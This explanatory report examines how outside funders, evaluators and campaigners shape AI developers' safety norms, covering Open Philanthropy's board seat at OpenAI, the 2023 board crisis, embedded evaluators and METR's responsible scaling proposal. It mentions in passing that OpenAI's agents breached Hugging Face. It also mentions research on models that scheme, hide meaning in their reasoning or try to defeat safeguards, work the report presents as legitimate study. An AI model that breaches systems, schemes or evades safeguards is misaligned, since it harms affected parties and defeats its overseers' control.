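# How outside funders, researchers and civil society influence AI developers' internal safety norms

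## What outside influence on safety norms means and how to tell whether it worked

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make most decisions about the models' safety themselves, including which tests to run, who sees the results and what would stop a release. People outside the companies have no legal power to change these decisions, so they try to influence the companies' internal safety norms. Foundations give grants, researchers test models and publish what they find, campaigners rate the companies against one another, and experts talk privately to executives and senior staff.

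An internal safety norm is a shared expectation within an AI developer about what its staff must do for safety. Some norms are written into policy and others are habits. For example, staff may be expected to test a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before the company releases it. Another norm is that only a few employees can access a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Norms can also govern how colleagues treat each other. An engineer who finds a safety problem may be expected to report it to someone who can delay a launch, and colleagues may be expected not to hold the report against them.

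A few organisations do much of this outside work. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. METR, a nonprofit, evaluates what the most advanced models can do and what risks follow. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, designs safeguards meant to work even if the model tries to defeat them. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds tools for examining how models behave. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit, grades developers on safety in a public index. Encode, which began as a youth-led group, campaigns for AI legislation. The Midas Project, a watchdog, checks whether AI companies keep their promises and campaigns when it thinks they have not.

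### Influence without compulsion

Influence is non-coercive when it works through money, argument, information, access or reputation. Law, litigation and public procurement are excluded because in those cases the company answers to a regulator, a court, or a government customer that can write safety terms into a contract.

Voluntary norms tend to turn into rules, which makes the two hard to separate over time. Before governments met developers in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frontier safety policies, which tie a model's capabilities to required safeguards. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that the summit's voluntary commitments drew on the three companies' policies. California went further in 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest developers to publish such a policy and follow it. Once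 a law like that applies, good conduct may simply be compliance. Evidence that whoever first proposed the norm had influence must then come from what the company did before the law applied, or from the law's text.

Governments also press companies without legislating. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, which said they would follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the US government review its models before release, under an executive order that *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) described as voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary too. Yet CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives dates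 from a White House meeting on 3 December, with an external auditor due by the end of the year and minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. A company risks little by declining a nonprofit's request, but it risks more by declining a request from a government that could regulate it. Funders and researchers therefore cannot take sole credit for changes that follow a government request.

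### From money to practice

Outside influence usually happens in steps. Someone supplies money or other support, which builds capacity outside the company, such as a team that can design a test for dangerous capabilities. The team reaches the company through a contract, a published method or a personal contact. The company then adopts a safety norm, and its staff change what they do.

Outside influence can fail at any stage, starting with funding. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay the evaluators. Access is also fragile because the company controls it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written-out reasoning, and then approved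 which non-public facts METR could disclose. Even when internal teams wanted outside experts to help evaluate models, some failed to bring them in because the timelines did not match and the budget was too small.

Much of what funders and researchers can easily count, such as grants, papers and meetings, comes early in the chain of influence. Even many of them may lead to no change inside a company.

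### Four levels of adoption

A company can adopt a norm to different degrees. It can state the norm in public, write it into policy, follow it in practice, or keep to it even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. The norm of testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, with outsiders doing some of the testing, illustrates all four.

At the Seoul summit, twenty companies stated the norm by undertaking to assess the risks of their frontier models at several stages, "including before deploying that model or system", and to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight signatories had not published a framework, including all three of the Chinese companies it counted.

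OpenAI makes the most detailed claims about what it does in practice. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company says it has supported outside evaluation of early checkpoints (saved versions of an unfinished model) before deployment since the launch of GPT-4. Answering a questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it said that the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model and had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. These are a company's statements about itself, but they are better evidence than a general assurance because the third parties it names could contradict them.

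A further test is whether a company keeps the norm when doing so would delay a release. In the *GPT-4o system card*, OpenAI wrote that METR and Apollo Research carried out their assessments after it had already deployed the text version of the model, though other testing may well have come earlier. A company would show that it keeps the norm under pressure if it held back a model because testing had found a problem or was running late, even though a rival was about to release. The Seoul signatories promised not to deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below their own thresholds, but that promise remains a public statement until a developer faces such a case.

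The levels don't always follow in order. A habit can exist for years before anyone writes it down, and staff can stop consulting a written policy.

### Decoupling, and what makes a norm bind

Organisations often adopt a policy on paper without changing their daily work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, called this decoupling. They argued that organisations adopt offices, programmes and policies partly because society regards them as proper, which brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. But such rules are general, so they conflict with the demands of particular tasks and the pressure to be efficient. An organisation could refuse the rules, cut itself off from outsiders, admit that its structure does not fit its work, or promise reform later, but each option has drawbacks. It is easier to keep structure and work separate. Managers keep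 goals vague, leave daily activity to professionals, and reduce inspection to a formality. Hospitals, for example, on this account treat patients but try to ignore data on cure rates.

Decoupling does not require bad faith. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff in decoupled organisations often work hard informally to get good results. They also expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper but differ widely in practice. By that reasoning, the spread of similar safety policies across AI developers is weak evidence that their practices are similar. Their article is theoretical and draws its main examples from schools and hospitals, so evidence on AI companies has to come from elsewhere.

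The largest body of evidence is in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 empirical studies of practitioners whose work touches on fairness, privacy, transparency or safety. Early studies often found that corporate principles were disconnected from the routines of technical teams. In one, organisations told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" when they could have been looking for harmful bias. Studies from 2023 onwards describe firmer arrangements: mandatory checklists, internal audits, and risk thresholds that a product must meet before deployment. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than building and shipping AI, and these reports span 2019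 to 2025.

On Deng and colleagues' reading, safety work lasts longer when it is part of steps that engineers have to go through anyway, such as product reviews, model evaluations and launch gates (the checks a product must clear before release). Work done separately from those steps is easy to drop when time or money is short. Safety work also needs an explicit owner, dedicated staff, a path for escalating concerns, and someone with the authority to decide. For testing before release, then, whether a launch can go ahead without the testers' agreement is much more informative than whether a testing team exists.

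The evidence for this advice is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the papers, and only two papers used controlled experiments, so the conclusions rest largely on what practitioners believe helped them. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. Most of the studies deal with older predictive systems, and the reviewers list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places that researchers still need to study. Legal requirements also do not guarantee that firms change their conduct. The review cites earlier scholarship on anti-discrimination and privacy law, where firms built compliance departments but changed little of their underlying conduct.

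### Why credit is hard to assign

When a company changes its practice, several forces have usually pushed it in the same direction at once. An example is OpenAI's decision to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Over the preceding summer, OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, researchers left Anthropic and warned publicly about the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then pledged to embed evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. The White House Accord followed later that month. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The breach, the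 researchers' warnings, Anthropic's pledge, the Accord and the lawsuit are all possible explanations, apart from any influence the evaluators or their funders may have had.

Observers disagree about whether OpenAI was forced to act. ITPro read OpenAI's statement as an admission that political pressure had forced it to, but OpenAI had written only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, held that no one was forcing the company to do anything, and noted that it cited the Accord but not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. By contrast, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both the company's own commitment and the Accord.

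The California lawsuit cannot have started the programme, since OpenAI was already finalising contracts with assessors in October, as CNBC reported. The evaluators' own part is harder to see. Even if others did the pushing in September, the evaluators needed to have staff, methods and a record of working with developers when the companies went looking for outside assessors. If so, whoever funded the evaluators' growth had an influence that no account of the autumn's events would show.

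Expected regulation is the least visible of these forces. Deng and colleagues found many papers in which the prospect of regulation led companies to write policies, hire staff and set up internal governance. A company that adopts a policy before any law exists may therefore be responding more to the law it expects than to the outsiders who recommended the policy.

### What would count as evidence

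Timing is the easiest thing to check. If a change follows an outsider's proposal and comes before any incident or bill that could explain it, that is some evidence of outside influence. But public dates can mislead, because companies may start discussing a change well before the news breaks. In September 2026, amid an uproar over AI safety, news broke that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint standards body, and the talks looked connected to the uproar. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that they had begun earlier, prompted by an essay that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, published in July.

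Documents can tie a change to its source more closely, for instance when a company's policy adopts an outsider's wording, test or threshold. They also let readers compare what a company promised with the terms it set. Altman had spoken of "employee level" access for evaluators, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described a much more restrictive pilot, in which Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance.

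The absence of documents proves less. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the 2023 commitments, using only what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for model weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the search found insufficient public evidence. Some companies may protect their weights well and have good reason not to describe how.

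Insiders can explain motives, which documents rarely record, but they have their own interests. When OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while the company cited breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Funders and campaigners also have interests, since they use their successes to raise money. An insider's account is most persuasive when it goes against the speaker's interests or matches a document the speaker did not write.

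The strongest test would be a comparison with companies that no outsider approached, but it is nearly impossible to run because there are few frontier developers, most hear from the same groups, and outsiders tend to approach companies that welcome them. Wang and colleagues found that companies which signed the White House commitments earlier tended to score higher. Signing may have changed them, or the companies that already did the most may have signed first. The study could not establish what any of them would have done without signing. A more modest comparison is sometimes possible. If one developer adopts a norm soon after outsiders bring it a specific proposal, and rivals that face the same incidents and expect the same laws do not adopt it, those shared pressures cannot explain the difference on their own.

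## An outside funder on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory a little over a year old. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. This is the most direct attempt by an outside funder to influence a developer's safety norms.

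### The terms

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained the grant's terms and its reasons for making it on a public page, which OpenAI staff reviewed before publication. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years as general support, so it did not have to spend the money on safety. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work, and he planned to visit about once a week for all-hands and other meetings.

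Karnofsky expected to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), "to the extent that there is promising work to be done". He also expected to press for intensive analysis of the policy problems AI might raise and for high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy hoped to bring OpenAI closer to groups that studied AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, another of its grantees. It did not specify how much OpenAI should spend on alignment or what tests it should run before releasing a model, so its influence depended on what Karnofsky could persuade his colleagues to do.

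OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy suggested a partnership. A research grant would have paid for particular projects, whereas a director could take part in decisions about the whole organisation.

### The argument for the grant

Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership rather than the money, and it was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, a few leading organisations would have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk, and would help determine whether safety research had good people and a good reputation. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It also thought that plans for ten or more years ahead were unreliable, so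 a close relationship with one of these two organisations would be more useful than any single line of research.

The foundation usually avoided supplying too much of an organisation's budget, but it was comfortable with this grant because OpenAI had other large sources of money. Elon Musk gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to PBS News. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) put total donations in OpenAI's first four years at about $137 million, of which the $30 million grant would be a little over a fifth. The yearly payments were a similar share of spending, since OpenAI's nonprofit listed $51 million in expenses for 2018, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Losing the grant would have hurt OpenAI but probably not forced it to close.

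People at the two organisations also had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and counted existing informal relationships as an advantage because they would make communication easier. But it had also relied heavily on its technical advisers when it singled out OpenAI and DeepMind, and its ties to OpenAI made it harder to judge the organisation independently.

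### The results, by the funder's own tests

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year. It would ask whether the partnership had made concrete differences to OpenAI's activities or changed its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading AI group, and how far it agreed with OpenAI's leaders about risk. After three years, it would review in more depth whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether Karnofsky's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one.

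Some of these tests are poor measures of influence. OpenAI plainly remained a leader, but it could have done so without Karnofsky, and a change in Open Philanthropy's thinking would count as a result even if OpenAI did nothing differently. The useful test is whether OpenAI's conduct changed.

OpenAI changed a good deal while Karnofsky was a director. In April 2018 it published a charter that warned against a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In March 2019, according to its own timeline, it announced a company within the nonprofit that could take investment and pay investors a limited return. It then released GPT-3, the language model on which it later built ChatGPT, without publishing the source code.

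It is hard to credit Karnofsky with any of these changes. Greater secrecy fitted a concern Open Philanthropy had raised, that some breakthroughs might be too dangerous to share. But OpenAI had already accepted this concern in published material by the time of the grant, and Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement. Commercial pressure also favored secrecy, since The Chronicle of Philanthropy attributed the new company to rising costs and the wish to release a competitive product. Karnofsky is more likely to have influenced the charter, which came a year into his term and matched his concerns. However, OpenAI already employed people who shared those concerns, and the charter is only a public statement.

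Karnofsky's own account is favourable but gives few details. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *History's most important century*, recorded while he was still co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, he was asked about the grant and said the seat had let the foundation help with governance "at a crucial early time". He said that OpenAI had set some important precedents, but he did not name them or any decision he had changed. Directors often cannot discuss what happens in board meetings, so his silence doesn't show that he changed nothing, but it leaves outsiders relying on the judgement of the person who made the grant and held the seat.

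### How the seat ended

Karnofsky stayed on the board for about 18 months after the three years of funding ended. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, the best public record, draws on tax filings and archived web pages. It shows that Karnofsky left in autumn 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic, a direct competitor, with her brother.

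Three people familiar with the attempt told the New York Times that the researchers who went on to found Anthropic had tried, before leaving OpenAI, to get the board to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Willison quotes the passage in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*. Karnofsky was then a director and had close ties to Dario Amodei, one of those researchers. The board kept Altman, so even if Karnofsky's seat gave safety-minded staff an ally, it did not give them a majority. His response to the request is not publicly known.

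Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre and previously at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in September 2021. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked her as his replacement, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Karnofsky described the arrangement as a seat "for a few years". After that, Open Philanthropy could at most recommend someone, and the board did not have to agree.

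### The November 2023 board crisis

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman. They were Toner; Tasha McCauley, a director since 2018; Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor, and within a week Altman was chief executive again. Toner and McCauley left the board.

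Both women have since said that they could not rely on what Altman told them. Toner said that he gave the board no notice of ChatGPT's launch and misled it about the company's safety standards (Lazzaro, 2024). In May 2026 McCauley testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she had doubted whether the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the commercial arm (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, supported the criticism of Altman's candour, saying that he told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). The jury found for OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*), but it was deciding Musk's claims, not whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

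Some observers saw the crisis as a delayed result of the 2017 grant. Loeber, writing the day after the firing, pointed out that Toner and McCauley both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy had largely funded, and questioned whether their votes were independent. But the two could not have removed Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo, neither of whom came to the board through Open Philanthropy. Chance also played a part, since three other directors had left earlier in 2023 and the remaining ones could not agree on replacements. Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed.

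The crisis is therefore weak evidence about whether Karnofsky did any good between 2017 and 2021, but much better evidence about how much influence a board seat gives. Directors can only question decisions they know about, and Toner complained that the chief executive controlled what the board knew. Karnofsky's weekly visits would at least have given him another source of information. The directors also had the formal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. California Insider quoted Altman as saying that although the board could legally fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure.

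### Did the grant help or harm?

Defenders of the grant say it gave someone worried about catastrophic risk a seat on OpenAI's board while OpenAI was small and its habits were still forming. Karnofsky accepted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that faster AI progress is bad in that it leaves less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI took the risks more seriously than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He also separated the value of the grant from the value of OpenAI, since much of the grant's purpose was to gain a say in early decisions. He called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been good or bad for the world.

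Critics think the grant helped speed up the race to build powerful AI. Their better argument is about reputation more than money. Open Philanthropy had hoped that close involvement with a leading laboratory would make safety work more respectable. The critics argue that its involvement also made OpenAI more respectable. In their view, people who worried about AI risk felt comfortable working at OpenAI because a prominent funder of work on that risk had endorsed it, and their work made OpenAI more capable.

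Some evidence supports part of this. When OpenAI was starting, co-founder Greg Brockman offered jobs to ten leading researchers at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. The Chronicle of Philanthropy attributed much of the appeal to OpenAI's nonprofit mission and researchers' fears about unchecked AI. A reputation for caution evidently helped OpenAI recruit. But these researchers joined before the grant, so OpenAI could attract such people without Open Philanthropy's endorsement.

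The effect of the money is similarly hard to judge. If other donors would have replaced it, the $30 million hardly accelerated anything. If OpenAI would instead have turned to commercial investors sooner, the grant may have delayed that move, or it may have let OpenAI make it with better research and a stronger bargaining position.

Several kinds of evidence could narrow the disagreement. Board minutes from 2017 to 2021 would show whether Karnofsky raised objections that changed a decision. Open Philanthropy's annual reviews would show what it believed it had achieved before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out, which makes them more useful than later recollections. Fundraising correspondence could show whether other donors were willing to fund OpenAI. Asking researchers who joined after March 2017 whether the grant affected their choice would test the critics' claim about reputation. DeepMind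 offers a rough comparison, because Open Philanthropy thought it equally important but had no director there. If alignment research grew as fast at DeepMind as at OpenAI, the case for Karnofsky's influence would be weaker.

The public evidence shows that Open Philanthropy gained access to OpenAI, which supports the favourable view of the grant, and that OpenAI benefited from looking careful, which supports the unfavourable view. It does not show how much the grant changed at OpenAI.

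### How commercial money weakened the funder

In 2018, $10 million, a third of Open Philanthropy's three-year grant, covered about a fifth of the nonprofit's expenses. Microsoft then invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. That is more than 400 times the whole grant. Training costs also rose, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to more than $100 million for a later model, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The whole grant would have paid for less than a third of the later model's training run.

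This did not directly reduce Karnofsky's voting power. He sat on the board of the nonprofit, which still governed the new company, and investing in the company did not give investors votes on that board. His share of the votes fell only because the board grew, from six directors at the end of 2017 to eight at the end of 2020. But the funder could no longer use its support as leverage. A donor has most leverage before it gives the money, and afterwards its main threat is to give no more. By the time Open Philanthropy's three-year review came due in 2020, Microsoft was already investing, and OpenAI could have managed without another $10 million a year.

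Commercial capital also gave investors and employees a reason to resist the board. Investors wanted a return, and employees held stakes whose value depended on the company's growth. In November 2023 the directors had the votes to remove Altman, but Microsoft offered jobs to him and the staff, and a funder with a board seat could do little about that.

OpenAI's nonprofit has since become rich, but it has not regained the position it had in 2017. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that it held 26% of the company after the 2025 restructuring, a stake worth about $130 billion. Its board still controls the business, but a $30 million grant could no longer make an outside philanthropist an important source of OpenAI's money. Coefficient Giving has since given a larger sum to an outside group, Redwood Research, in a $36 million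 grant described in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

Expertise may still earn an outsider a seat on OpenAI's board. In September 2026 Christiano, one of the two advisers named in Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosures, joined the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify. That disclaimer addresses critics' complaint about the grant, although a company can gain credibility from a director's reputation whatever the director says.

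### Safety-minded investors in DeepMind and Anthropic

Other people worried about AI have bought shares instead of making grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Musk were both early investors in DeepMind, and Musk said he had invested partly to keep an eye on the technology. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the early investors lost whatever influence their shares had given them. Tallinn later led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021. A shareholder can keep a stake for longer than a typical grant lasts, but each new round of investment shrinks that stake unless the shareholder buys more. Shareholders also profit when the company grows, which gives them a reason not to press for precautions that would reduce profits.

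Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, took a stake in Anthropic in 2024 with the stated aim of maintaining the company's ethical commitments. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported no resulting change at Anthropic. To influence OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, Omidyar Network helped petition California's attorney general, an approach that relies on legal power.

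Anthropic has tried to separate control from money through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and gain the power to appoint a majority of its board over time. Dario Amodei told TIME that OpenAI's crisis had made him more confident in Anthropic's structure, and that its checks made such a breakdown much less likely. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025 after he had joined Anthropic, Karnofsky said he had once favoured unusual governance structures because they seemed hard to undo, but had become "less positive" after seeing how they could go wrong in unexpected ways and provoke a backlash. He described Anthropic's trust as an experiment that guaranteed nothing. Karnofsky has disclosed that his wife owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so his doubts about the trust run against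 his financial interest.

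## How funded outside research became company policy

Foundations pay for AI safety research partly in the hope that developers will use it. The research reaches a company mainly when the company hires people who learned to do it elsewhere, often on a grant, or adopts a proposal that outsiders wrote. Sometimes a person helps write a proposal and later takes a job at a company that adopted it.

### What the grants pay for

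Between January 2024 and late 2025, Coefficient Giving gave more than $205 million to nonprofits, universities and individual researchers working on the risks of advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. The $205 million is almost seven times what the foundation gave OpenAI in 2017.

Much of the technical work got its funding through open competition. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy, as the foundation was then called, listed 21 research areas and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from access to commercial models to a new research organisation. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and the foundation aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal.

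The foundation marked eight areas as favourites. One was control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would still work if AI systems tried to get round them. Another was whether the reasoning that models write out could carry hidden meanings. It set a high bar for three other areas, including entirely new approaches to aligning AI far more capable than people. It acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects its grant evaluators knew.

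Companies do much safety research themselves, so a funder has to consider what they would leave undone. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving how models learn from human feedback, and 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers. Only one paper was about building deliberately misaligned models to study, and none were about controlling models that might work against their developers or about the risks when several AI systems interact. Unpublished work may fill some of these gaps.

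Open Philanthropy's list had no separate entry for interaction between AI systems, but it did cover deliberate misalignment and control, so the money went partly to areas where the companies were doing little. Delaney and colleagues also looked at the companies' incentives, which suggest why neglected research may be hard to get adopted. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, and companies had a commercial reason to use it because it also made models more helpful. Much of the research that philanthropists fund gives companies no such commercial reason to adopt it.

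### People trained outside and hired inside

The best-known training programme is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reported that applications had risen roughly twentyfold in three years and that MATS was now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. MATS says on its website that about 80% of its alumni work on AI safety. That figure doesn't distinguish between jobs at Anthropic and jobs at METR, and some of the alumni would have entered the field anyway. It also doesn't measure whether those who joined a company changed what the company did.

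Companies attract these people with pay and access to advanced models. The average stipend for a computer science doctorate is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models, although some employees report little more access than academics have. Funders have accepted that some grantees will leave for industry. Open Philanthropy told prospective professors they could apply for money to start a laboratory even if they thought they might take an industry job instead.

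An outside researcher hired by a company can turn a published method into a routine test and argue for it in internal meetings, but the public loses an independent critic. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. He said this scrutiny affected which projects people were willing to start. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered having room for research with no commercial use but thought this was probably harder now.

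The effect of the loss depends on who fills the vacancy. MATS has plenty of applicants, but a beginner can't replace someone who has run evaluations at several companies and knows what developers tend to leave out. Some experienced people also move from developers to outside groups. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers, and its *Progress Report* (2025) announced the hiring of Tom Cunningham, an economist most recently at OpenAI. Such hires give outside groups inside knowledge, but also mean that many of the people checking the companies learned the job at those companies.

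### The worry about uniform thinking

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, who began the work at Princeton, and several colleagues studied the AI safety community as an "epistemic culture", a group with its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examined its online forums and career advice, its forecasts of AI progress, its safety research, and its prize competitions. The paper begins with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads about AI risk on forums, decides on a career in the field, and takes a job building language models at a technology company, while reading safety research on the same forums in the evenings.

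On their account, recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, supplied many of the founding ideas. Members of the community then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, and so continue to influence how all of them think about AI. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors had taken money from a fund set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried without asking what ideas lay behind it. She wanted such funding disclosed, as people expect when a tobacco company funds research, and thought disclosure would show some voices crowding out others.

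The study explains well how new hires could bring a shared outlook into a company. It doesn't trace a particular idea to a particular decision, so it can't show that a broader field would have produced different safety policies. Ahmed also has her own position on AI safety policy, and told Hendrix that policymakers were giving in to a "manufactured urgency" about AI safety and neglecting problems they could solve now.

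Mechanistic interpretability shows how hard it is to tell who is influencing whom. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and blamed the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, funders were helping to spread a company's priorities to outsiders. But in 2025 Open Philanthropy asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied tool in the field, so it was also trying to prevent everyone from working on the same thing.

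Independent checking would catch some of the errors that a close community shares, but it seems to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone as a pilot for a larger study, so the result is only indicative. Still, a lack of outside checking matters when companies turn such research into policy.

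### The proposal for responsible scaling

The clearest example of a proposal that companies adopted came from METR, then a project called ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that a developer decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous to handle with its current safeguards, and what it would do if a model reached them.

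METR said a good policy had five parts. The developer would name the dangerous capabilities that set the limit, describe the protections it needed, and test often enough to get early warning. It would be ready to pause if a model passed the limit before the protections were good enough. It would also let others check that it was following the policy, and would not change it hastily or in secret.

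METR gave biological weapons as an example. If a model could walk a would-be terrorist through making one, the developer would have to stop users from getting that help and stop anyone from stealing the model. If it could not prevent misuse, it would not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would secure the model as well as possible and stop building similar models until its security improved.

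METR credited Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, with much of the proposal's intellectual content, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky was still at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder.

The group foresaw that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so it allowed an exception. A developer could carry on if rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

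Some readers feared that voluntary policies would replace law. METR originally described these policies as "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe, wording that survives in a copy of ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Practices*. In October 2023 METR revised the passage to say that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it did not intend them to replace regulation.

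### Anthropic adopts it first

The evidence for METR's influence on Anthropic's policy is more direct than in most cases of outside influence. Anthropic published the policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page appeared, but METR had already been consulting several parties. Anthropic acknowledged METR's role in "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing.

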